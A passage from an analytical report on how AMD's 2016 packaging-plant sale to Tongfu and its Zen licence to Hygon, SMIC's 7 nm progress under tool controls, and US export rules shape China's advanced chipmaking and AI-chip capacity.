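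AMD was short of money at the time. It announced the packaging sale on the same day as a quarterly loss of $197 million, which bit-tech's *AMD reports $197 million loss for Q3 2015* described as worse than the gloomiest forecasts. AMD received about $320 million for the plants after tax and costs, and the licence for its processor design was worth another $293 million plus royalties.

### Why packaging came to matter for AI chips

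Once a fab has finished a wafer, a packaging plant saws it into chips and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals between the chip and the rest of the computer. AMD's plants made flip-chip packages, in which the chip sits face down on a grid of tiny solder bumps. The plant melts the bumps to join the chip to the substrate, then fills the gap around them with resin to keep them from cracking as the chip heats and cools. It usually adds a metal lid to draw off heat, then tests the finished part.

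Wilcox (2026) points out in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* that this was mature, high-volume work in 2016. AI processors made packaging more important because their speed depends heavily on how fast they can fetch data from memory. In a newer kind of package, called 2.5D, stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor on a slice of silicon. The wiring on that slice is much finer than on a substrate, so far more connections fit between the processor and memory.

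Packaging also lets a designer split a large processor into several smaller chips, called chiplets, so that a defect spoils less silicon. Suppose a fab leaves an average of one random defect in every 10 square centimetres. A chip of 8 square centimetres then has no defects about 45% of the time (e^−0.8), and a chip of 2 square centimetres about 82% of the time (e^−0.2). With five times as many defects, the figures fall to about 2% and 37%. Good packaging is therefore most useful to a company whose fab has poor yields, and the US has tried to put Chinese chipmakers in that position through its controls on tools.

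### What Tongfu bought

Tongfu, then called Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, packages chips for other companies. In October 2015 it agreed to buy 85% of AMD's plants in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and Penang, in Malaysia. AMD's *8-K* (2016), a filing with US securities regulators, records that the sale closed on 29 April 2016 for about $371 million. AMD kept the other 15%. These were AMD's only plants, and selling them completed the move out of manufacturing that it had begun by spinning off its fabs as GlobalFoundries.

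A Chinese state fund provided most of the money, according to Tongfu's reply to questions from China's securities regulator, 通富微电's *关于《中国证监会行政许可项目审查一次反馈意见通知书》之反馈意见回复（修订稿）* (2016). The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which the Chinese government set up to build the country's chip industry, committed about $278 million, or 74% of the total, and Tongfu committed $100 million. The fund sent no managers or engineers to the plants and planned to exchange its holding for about 15% of Tongfu's shares.

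About 1,700 employees came with the plants, including the managers of both sites, according to AMD (2015). AMD also promised engineering and other help for a limited period. Unlike SMIC, which had to reproduce IBM's recipe on its own tools, Tongfu took over a recipe that was already running on machines the same staff had tuned, so it had no yield lots to wait for. In the seven months after the sale closed, the plants packaged 37.4 million chips, 55% more than in the same months of 2015. AMD had sent them more work, partly to help them reach a profit target of $20 million a year.

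### The terms of the packaging licence

The summary in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2015) calls the licence "non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable". Tongfu's 2016 filing gives more detail, and together the two documents describe these terms:

- The plants may use all the technology that AMD was actually using there, on the day the sale closed, to assemble, test, mark and pack chips.
- They pay nothing for it, and the right is permanent.
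- They may use it only for business at the two sites. They cannot transfer it, and they have only a limited right to sublicense it.
- They may improve the technology for use at those sites. AMD gets a free licence to the rights in any improvement they make in the first five years, but they don't have to show AMD how it works.
- The right continues after the agreement ends, even if AMD ends the agreement because of a serious breach.

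The terms don't restrict whose chips the plants may package. In the same filing, Tongfu forecast that customers other than AMD would provide 32% of the plants' revenue in 2021, up from 1% in late 2016.

AMD's trademark licence to the plants has different terms. It ends automatically if AMD's stake falls below 5%, and AMD can end it if control of a plant changes without its approval. AMD and Tongfu could presumably have made the technology licence end in some circumstances too, for instance if the US government restricted the technology, but Tongfu's description of the contract includes no such clause. A buyer paying $371 million for two factories would have been reluctant to accept one, since it could not have run them without the technology.

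### Whether the 2025 packaging rules affect it

US rules that took effect in 2025 require foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have the chips packaged by a company that BIS has approved. No Chinese company is on the approved list, and the Penang plant cannot join it because its parent is Chinese.

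Wilcox argues that these rules cannot restrict the technology Tongfu already holds, because they govern shipments of chips and AMD handed over its technology nine years before the rules existed. On this reading, no US rule stops Tongfu from using AMD's methods at the two sites for any customer.

That is probably right about the technology, but export rules restrict the plants more than it suggests. Tongfu would struggle to get AI chips to package from TSMC or any other foundry that follows US rules. BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear chips from designers that lack approval. It also began requiring export licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. AMD's own chips may therefore still be able to pass through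 Penang, but other companies' chips would face more obstacles. The rules have much less effect on processors made by a Chinese fab and packaged at the Suzhou plant, because those chips need never leave China.

The value of the licence also depends on how much of AMD's 2016 technology is useful for AI chips today. Every product on the contract's list came in a flip-chip package, which Tongfu already offered before the sale. The plants were evidently better at flip-chip work than Tongfu, since Evertiq reported that its chairman, Shi Mingda, expected the deal to raise that work to "a world-class level". Tongfu told the regulator that the plants relied on 61 core AMD patents. Most cover topics such as solder, resin, heat and warping, and only one covers through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that 2.5D packages rely on.

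AMD and its co-owners filed 40 of the 61 patents before the end of 2006. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so about two thirds have probably expired and anyone may now use them. The unpublished settings and working habits are harder to value. Wilcox calls the licensed methods a foundation for advanced packaging. That is plausible, because even a 2.5D assembly has to go on a substrate, but the methods fall some way short of the whole process.

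Tongfu's newer skills seem to have come from elsewhere. Chen, of the Chinese news service JW Insights, reported that Tongfu was mass-producing chiplet-based products for AMD. Tongfu has also filed its own patents on hybrid bonding, which joins chips without solder bumps, according to SemiWiki's *TongFu Microelectronics is investing in hybrid bonding intellectual property*. Some of this must draw on what the company learned at the AMD plants. But Tongfu probably learned more from AMD's orders after 2016 than from the licence, since each new product brought new specifications and problems. By December 2016 AMD had already moved ten products that the contract didn't list to the plants.

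### What no public document shows

No public document shows that Tongfu has used AMD's technology to package another company's AI chips. But the plants quickly took on other customers. By the end of 2016, the American chip designer Broadcom had a product in volume production at Penang and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE was starting volume production at Suzhou, though neither product was described as an AI chip.

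Wilcox reports that the same 2016 filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. Tongfu declined to answer when asked on investor websites whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips, Huawei's main AI processors. It could have a commercial reason to keep a customer's business private, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

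The plants' role in AMD's own AI processors is also unclear. Liang, in *China-based Tongfu Microelectronics underpins AMD's new MI300 APU*, writes that Tongfu had a part in the MI300, a 2023 design that combines several chips. Wilcox credits TSMC with the 2.5D packaging of a closely related model, the MI300X. Both could be correct if TSMC joined the chips and memory and Tongfu handled a later step, such as final assembly or testing.

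It is also unclear where the licence applies. In 2022 the Penang business announced a new site, costing about $454 million, at Batu Kawan on the mainland side of Penang state. The licence covers business at the existing plants, and whether that includes a new building nearby depends on definitions that neither company has published. AMD would have little reason to object if the new plant packaged AMD's chips. If engineers carried AMD's methods to one of Tongfu's other factories, AMD might never find out.

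### AMD's processor licence to Hygon

AMD's other deal was for a processor design, so the buyer still needed a foundry to make the chips. The design used x86, the set of basic instructions that most PC and server software relies on. Few companies have the right to make x86 processors, and AMD shares some of its rights with Intel under a cross-licensing agreement.

The deal was apparently structured to satisfy AMD's agreement with Intel by keeping the x86 technology in a company that AMD controlled. The Chinese partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), a group of public and private investors that included the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to TechPowerUp, AMD owned 51% of one joint venture, HMC, which held the design. HMC licensed it to a second venture, Hygon, in which AMD held 30%. Hygon designed the processors and had an outside foundry make them.

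AMD's income from the processor licence depended on the transfer going well. Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen* reports that the $293 million came in instalments linked to delivery dates, and that AMD would also earn a royalty on each processor sold. In the Tongfu deal, by contrast, AMD received payment for the plants when the sale closed.

Hygon began producing its Dhyana processors in 2018, two years after its contract with AMD and about a year after AMD launched its own server chips on the same design, called Zen. Hygon had not made an x86 processor before. TechSpot's *No Zen 2 for you* describes the Dhyana as sold only in China and virtually identical to AMD's EPYC server processor apart from its identification numbers.

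AMD stopped sharing new designs before the US government stepped in. In early June 2019, when AMD was about to launch Zen 2, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company would not license any design beyond the first Zen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). The original agreement covered only one core design, according to DV Hardware's *Chinese Hygon Dhyana x86 processors get tested (AMD Zen based)*. Hygon would therefore have had only first-generation Zen even without export controls.

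The Commerce Department added Hygon, HMC and THATIC to the Entity List later that month. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reports the department's reason, which was that the supercomputer maker Sugon, a part-owner of the venture, was acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. AMD told critics of the deal that it had briefed US agencies beforehand and that none had objected. If so, the government could have stopped the Hygon deal, as it could have stopped IBM's contract, but it allowed both.

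The listing also restricted technical data and engineering support, though it is unclear how much of either AMD was still sending by then. It left Hygon with the design files and what its engineers had learned from two years of working with them.

Hygon survived the listing, went public in Shanghai in 2022, and sells later generations of x86 server processors as well as AI accelerators. Some observers had thought the listing would finish the company, and DV Hardware's review of the Dhyana called the project dead "for all intents and purposes". The licence seems to have given Hygon enough of a start to continue. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the newer chips still comes from AMD's design.

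### What the buyers kept and what they lost

Hygon kept a complete processor design but lost access to AMD's next one. AMD's rivals could expect it to release a better design every year or two, while Hygon had to improve a 2017 design on its own. Hygon also depended on a foundry to make its chips. AMD's first Zen chips used GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process, and moving a design to another foundry means redoing much of its physical layout with a different design kit. The US government could therefore also limit Hygon by restricting which foundries could make its chips.

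Tongfu's technology became outdated more slowly because AMD, which supplied it, was also Tongfu's biggest customer. The 2016 licence covers only methods in use that year, but AMD has kept sending the plants new products that require newer methods. A control on future technology would therefore affect Tongfu more than a ban on using the old technology, provided that the control also covered what AMD discloses in the normal course of business. Without AMD's orders, Tongfu would still have working plants and experienced workers, and could keep packaging older kinds of chip as long as it could buy parts and materials.

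Such a control would hurt AMD because it depends on Tongfu. According to Wilcox, AMD's purchases from the two plants reached $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. That is about four times what Tongfu paid for its 85% share of the plants. Chen puts Tongfu's share of AMD's packaging and testing orders above 80%. Wilcox concludes that no other supplier could take on this volume for AMD's main processors, so sanctions on Tongfu would disrupt AMD's products.

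This is likely to be true in the short run, though Wilcox doesn't show how long a switch would take. The 2016 contract reserved 27 of 43 listed product versions for the two plants and let AMD also use other packaging companies for the remaining 16. AMD therefore had some experience with a second supplier. Tongfu told its regulator that bringing in a new supplier meant long testing and a risk of unstable quality. AMD could probably move its work over several years if it had a reason to pay for the change.

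Listing Hygon hurt AMD much less than listing Tongfu would. AMD bought no essential parts from the Hygon venture, and by 2019 its Zen processors were selling well enough that it no longer needed the licensing income. The US government could therefore act against Hygon without harming an American company's main business. Acting against Tongfu would be a harder choice, even if evidence emerged that its Suzhou plant was packaging AI chips for Huawei.

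Tongfu's dependence on AMD also gives AMD some influence. In March 2026 the Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked Tongfu to explain this reliance and how export controls might affect its overseas business. AMD had accounted for more than half of Tongfu's sales in every period under review, according to a translation of Tongfu's reply. AMD could make future orders conditional on which other customers the plants serve. It can also veto strategic partnerships between the plants and its direct competitors while it holds at least 5% of the plants. The veto doesn't cover ordinary packaging orders, and AMD would lose it by selling most of its remaining stake. Tongfu would keep the technology licence whether or not AMD sold.

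## SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips under tool controls

In 2007 SMIC licensed IBM's 45 nm process but had too little money for tools. By 2020 it had a large stock of imported tools, but there is no public record that it licensed a 7 nm process from a foreign company. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List that December, and the Dutch government had already blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Despite these controls, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

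### How older machines print finer patterns

SMIC's best lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In the immersion version, a film of water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine focus the light more sharply. The closest line spacing that one exposure can print is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, that is 193 / (2 × 1.35), or about 71 nm, though in practice fabs stay near 80 nm. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, has a theoretical limit of about 20 nm.

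The finest features of a 7 nm chip are 30 to 40 nm apart, so a fab without EUV has to make them in stages. Engineers call this multiple patterning. One common method works like this:

1. The machine prints lines at twice the spacing the fab wants, for example 80 nm apart.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. The strips of film that stood on either side remain, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart.
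4. It etches this pattern into the layer below.

Repeating the second and third steps on the new lines halves the spacing again. The method makes only long parallel lines, so the fab usually needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires.

SMIC has published little about its processes. The best public measurements of its newest, N+3, come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose laboratory cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. N+3 follows two 7 nm versions, N+1 and N+2. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) used the spacing of each layer's lines to infer how SMIC had patterned it.

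| Layer in N+3 | Spacing of lines | How SMIC probably made it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | Printed at 128 nm, halved twice |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Halved twice |
| Second wiring layer | 38 nm | Halved once |
| Third wiring layer | 40 nm | Halved once |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Close to the limit of a single exposure |

The lowest wiring layer in TSMC's comparable N6 process has a spacing of about 40 nm, which requires halving the spacing of the printed pattern only once. SMIC spaced the wires in that layer more tightly to reach a similar density.

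The extra steps have three drawbacks for SMIC. Wafers spend longer in the fab. More chips are also lost. If 99.9% of chips survived each step, 100 extra steps would ruin nearly a tenth of the chips that would otherwise have worked. And every additional exposure takes time on a lithography machine, so the same number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The total number of exposures SMIC adds is unclear. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for paying clients, has studied one of SMIC's chips. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks, but the public summary doesn't give the number of added exposures.

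James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had already made 7 nm products without EUV. The ban on EUV sales therefore left 7 nm within SMIC's reach but made smaller nodes much harder. James expects multiple patterning to take SMIC to 5 nm and possibly 3 nm, with lower yields and higher costs that the Chinese government might accept for the sake of self-sufficiency.

### What the teardowns found

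SMIC's first known 7 nm chips mined cryptocurrency. They were a relatively easy start because they don't need the dense SRAM that a phone processor does. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* reports that SMIC had been working on 7 nm for a long time before the chips appeared.

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, and TechInsights confirmed that SMIC had made its processor on the second version of its 7 nm process. Huawei had been unable to buy such chips from TSMC since 2020. SMIC could now make a complex chip with a built-in 5G modem in large enough quantities to supply a phone model.

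The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025. Some press reports had described its process, N+3, as 5 nm, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. They expect SMIC's next process to reach about 138 million, which would match TSMC's 5 nm. N+3 has roughly four fifths of that density, so "5 nm-class" somewhat overstates it.

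The chip's density also makes it look better than it performs. Apple's low-power core does integer arithmetic 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's main core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's newer TSMC process and better core design both contribute to that difference, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Ahmad and Wagner rate the Kirin 9030's overall performance as equal to that of leading Android phones from three years earlier.

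| Milestone | Leader | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips on sale | TSMC, mass production by 2018 | July 2022 at the latest, perhaps July 2021 | About 3 to 4 years |
| First phone with a 7 nm processor | Apple and Huawei phones with TSMC chips, late 2018 | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | Almost 5 years |
| First phone with a 5 nm processor | Apple and Huawei phones with TSMC chips, late 2020 | Not yet at that density in late 2025 | More than 5 years |

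The controls did not visibly lengthen SMIC's lag at 7 nm, since it had already lagged about five years at 14 nm, measured by first revenue. SMIC went from its first 14 nm revenue to selling 7 nm chips in under three years, faster than it had gone from 45/40 nm to 28 nm with IBM's help. Fortune (2026) also puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC, but does not name a milestone.

Yet McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a US congressional committee in *Protecting the Foundation* that the gap had widened from two generations in 2019 to three. Both claims can be true, because McGuire compares the best process on each side at a given date. TSMC kept moving to new nodes after 2022, while SMIC refined its 7 nm process.

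### Yield, wafers and AI chips

Public estimates all suggest that SMIC's yields are low, but they are poor evidence. According to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, Morgan Stanley expected 30% of SMIC's AI chips to work by the end of 2025. That figure comes from a snippet of a report posted on social media. Tom's Hardware reports that about one in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, meets its target specification. Some of the others could still be usable in cheaper products. For N+3, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC has packed the wires so tightly.

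The same process can have a low yield on AI chips and a decent yield on phone chips, because AI chips are much larger. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. If 30% of these dies have no defects, and defects fall at random, there are about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 78% of phone processors of 140 square millimetres would work. This may be why Huawei cut the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres. About 48% of dies that size would work at the same defect rate.

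Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of two or more. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts current output for all of China at under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. These figures are presumably monthly, though TrendForce doesn't say so, since Morgan Stanley had SMIC making 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips alone. SemiAnalysis counts capacity and Nikkei counts output, which could explain some of the difference if many of SMIC's lines are new or half used.

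Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, its 2026 output would come to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. SMIC accounts for only part of the 2025 total, because many of the dies in the Ascend 910C reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, in breach of US controls.

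Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's AI chip production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) attributes the limit to a shortage of SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI attributes it to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock to run out in 2026. China's own memory makers could supply HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory.

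The answer depends on SMIC's capacity, as a rough calculation shows. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller Ascend dies or 80 of the larger ones. At the yields above, the 1.5 million chips would need fewer than 6,000 wafers a month, even if SMIC made every die. In 2023 analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones a year, most or all with SMIC processors, which would take about 14,000 wafers a month. Together, the phones and AI chips would need about 20,000. If SMIC's output is near Nikkei's figure, Huawei's phones and AI chips are already competing for wafers, and other Chinese designers are left with almost none. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC has wafers to spare and memory is the tighter limit.

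### The case that tools set the limit

According to McGuire, tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell more than 80% of them. A fab with only Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a node that dates from 2004. On this view, SMIC reached 7 nm because it could still buy foreign tools, and it has stalled short of 5 nm because it cannot buy EUV machines.

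The record of what SMIC was allowed to buy is the strongest support for this view. The 2020 Entity List rule set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and hardly any tool met that description. CSIS's industry sources said that in some cases fabs can reuse over 90% of their equipment between 14 nm and the next nodes. Exporters pointed this out in their licence applications, which officials often approved. Tools that American companies made in places such as Singapore and Malaysia sometimes needed no export licence at all.

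Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, the US government approved $41.9 billion of export licences for SMIC's suppliers, according to Global Trade Alert's *Suppliers of SMIC receives USD 41.9 billion worth of export licenses* (2021). CSIS counts 188 licences in that total. The sum is more than four times SMIC's 2025 revenue, so SMIC can have used only a fraction of it at the time. It covers everything suppliers had permission to sell, and doesn't show how much of that was equipment for advanced chips. But it does show that the Entity List was no great obstacle to SMIC in those months. After August 2021, according to CSIS's sources, officials denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced sites.

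Fuller (2023), a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, argues that SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 Pro was "a direct result of loose licensing". In October 2022 the US government extended its tool controls from listed companies to all advanced chipmaking in China, but Fuller found that officials still approved many applications. SMIC also ordered machines in the name of its older fabs, although only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use them. SMIC got spare parts through third-party vendors, some of them probably its own subsidiaries. One vendor was next to SMIC's Beijing fab.

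Fuller relies on unnamed industry sources for much of this, and the timing only partly fits. SMIC had been developing the N+2 process since at least early 2020, before it was on the Entity List, and was selling 7 nm chips before the October 2022 rules. American toolmakers' sales to China jumped in the third quarter of 2023, too late to help with the Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale that August. The licences of 2020 and 2021 therefore explain the phone's chip better than anything officials approved after October 2022. The later purchases probably mattered more for how many wafers SMIC could make.

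Fuller also predicted that strict licensing, together with a lack of servicing for SMIC's existing machines, would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. Instead SMIC brought out N+3. That could mean the prediction was wrong, but it could also mean that controls never became strict enough to test it. McGuire's testimony in November 2025 supports the second explanation and lists four main gaps:

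- The Dutch and Japanese governments still allowed sales of some DUV machines that can make advanced chips. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.
- Engineers from allied toolmakers still worked on site at SMIC's and Huawei's fabs. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.
- Chinese toolmakers could no longer buy most American components but could still buy Japanese and European ones.
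- Many fabs with ties to SMIC and Huawei were not on the Entity List, and some listed SMIC subsidiaries faced looser licensing than their parent.

McGuire helped design US controls and wants them tightened, so the testimony is advocacy. But the purchase figures come from a congressional investigation of the toolmakers, and they make it hard to argue that SMIC had been cut off. The three largest American toolmakers sold China over $20 billion of equipment in 2024.

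The tools argument is weaker as an explanation of why SMIC got as far as it did. Access to tools was necessary for 7 nm, but most companies that had it didn't get there. UMC, for example, could buy any tool it wanted and never brought a 10 nm process to market.

### Know-how without a licence

SMIC's first 7 nm chips are the best evidence that know-how was a limit separate from equipment. According to CSIS, SMIC in 2021 needed experience with the equipment it already had, not necessarily more equipment. SMIC took about two years to get from simple mining chips to a phone processor. It also had a 14 nm FinFET process to build on, a co-chief executive who had led the same transition at Samsung, and, according to CSIS, substantial technical advice from foreigners. After October 2022, US rules allowed only non-Americans to give that advice.

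heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* repeats a claim that SMIC copied TSMC's first 7 nm process. If that is true, SMIC obtained something close to a foreign process platform without a contract that a government could review.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, now offers a better test. It was making logic chips no smaller than 22 nm when it began research on 7 nm in 2025. It worked with Huawei and Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier, and planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Reuters could not find out how Hua Hong had got the capability.

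Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction, not by choice. They give no source, and none of the companies has confirmed it. But a licence would explain how Hua Hong could jump from 22 nm past 14 nm in about two years, close to the time GlobalFoundries took to bring up Samsung's process. Hua Hong has not reported yields or shipments, so this compares its plan with GlobalFoundries' result.

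If SMIC did license the process to Hua Hong, US export controls on technology probably came too late to matter, since the transfer would be between two Chinese companies inside China. The US government could still restrict the tools. McGuire had warned in 2025 that Hua Hong's advanced fabs were not on the Entity List, so the company could have been buying machines that SMIC could not. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to suppliers imposing new licence requirements on two Hua Hong sites, according to TrendForce. One was Fab 6 in Shanghai, where Hua Hong was developing its 7 nm process. Huawei was reportedly planning to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

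### Chinese-made tools

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground quickly, but mostly in older fabs. McGuire puts their share of the home market at 14% in 2023, more than double their share in 2020. Fuller breaks the market down by type of machine. The Chinese company AMEC supplied 29% of Hua Hong's etching machine purchases in the first ten months of 2022. Chinese companies supplied a quarter of the deposition machines bought by Chinese foundries, up from 8.5% in 2020. They had no commercial sales of lithography machines and had made very little progress in the inspection and measuring machines that a fab uses to find out why its chips fail.

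That last gap is a problem for a company that relies on multiple patterning, which compounds the small alignment errors those machines detect. Some of the larger claims about Chinese tools are also overstated. Chinese toolmakers were widely reported to have won almost half of orders in early 2023, but that figure counted machines instead of their value and left out most of the advanced fabs.

SMIC uses some Chinese tools for N+3, alongside foreign machines bought before 2022, according to 3DTested. Neither teardown firm has published a breakdown of the tools by origin, and it is hard to tell from a finished chip who built the machines. In late 2024 ASML's chief executive estimated that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. ASML has an interest in the subject, but no Chinese lithography machine is in volume production, which is consistent with a long wait.

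### Weaker chips in larger systems

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. SMIC's node matters less if performance depends on the whole system.

Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. However, Nvidia's rack lets every chip communicate with every other at full speed, which Huawei can't do across thousands of chips. Traffic between distant chips has to share links, so a large system works well only if software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works. Larger systems also need more chips, which is a problem for a company short of memory and perhaps of wafers.

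The performance gap between individual American and Huawei AI chips is growing. The most powerful American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be about seventeen times as powerful by 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 until late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a later article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

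Chinese commentators also point to SMIC's sales. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and quotes observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whatever the US does. The revenue is weak evidence about 7 nm because SMIC's co-chief executive credited demand for power, specialty memory and controller chips, which generally don't need an advanced process.

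In the longer run, Huawei is relying on stacking. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area for its first folded phone chip, in 2026, and aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Stacking doesn't improve the transistors themselves, and TSMC's customers can stack better ones. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got a higher density than they expect Huawei to reach in 2031.

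Yield is a problem here too, because a stack works only if both layers do. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, as in an example from Epoch AI, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of the largest AI dies would. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

Stacking also needs tools, but China can still import many of them. According to Epoch AI, US export controls don't cover the machines that align and bond wafers or those that bond single dies to a wafer. Chinese companies appear to be buying such machines. Besi, the leading Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

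## Whether today's export rules reach process licensing

IBM would need an export licence to license its latest process to SMIC today, and BIS would almost certainly refuse it. US rules now cover nearly every process licence at 16 nm or below that an American company could sign with a Chinese chipmaker. They cover much less when the seller is foreign, and very little once the know-how is in China.

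US export controls cover process licences only through rules that BIS wrote mainly for tools and chips. These rules apply because of who the buyer is, which fab will use the know-how, or what the know-how is for.

### SMIC's entry on the Entity List

BIS added SMIC and a group of its subsidiaries to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, including every confidential document in a process platform, however old the process. The listing therefore covers the process technology that SMIC's 2007 VEU approval left out.

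SMIC's 2020 Entity List entry presumed refusal only for items unique to 10 nm and below, so an application to export a 14 nm recipe would have been considered on its merits. A later rule on advanced fabs is stricter.

The list applies only to companies that BIS names, so an unnamed subsidiary is legally a different buyer. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change two months later, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then an American company could deal with an unnamed SMIC subsidiary without breaching the listing, though it should check carefully where the documents would end up, because SMIC owns the subsidiary.

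### Advanced fabs and American staff

BIS introduced the rule on fabs in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing China's use of advanced chips in military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and in human rights abuses. It revised the rule a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, as of February 2025, requires an export licence for any item under the EAR if the exporter knows that the item will help develop or produce chips for a fab in China that makes "advanced-node" chips. For logic, BIS defines these as chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that are not flat. Intel's 22 nm process would count because it used FinFETs, which are not flat.

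Because this rule covers "any item", it applies to a process licence without the "required" test that keeps much of a recipe off the control list. So even a cleaning step that fabs have used since 90 nm needs an export licence if it is going to an advanced Chinese fab.

Three other parts of the rule affect licensors:

- If the exporter doesn't know which node a Chinese fab runs, it still needs an export licence for chip technology on the control list, including the lightly controlled kinds.
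- Design software, and technology for it, needs an export licence if a designer will use it for an advanced chip that a Chinese fab will make. This may cover some of what goes into a process design kit.
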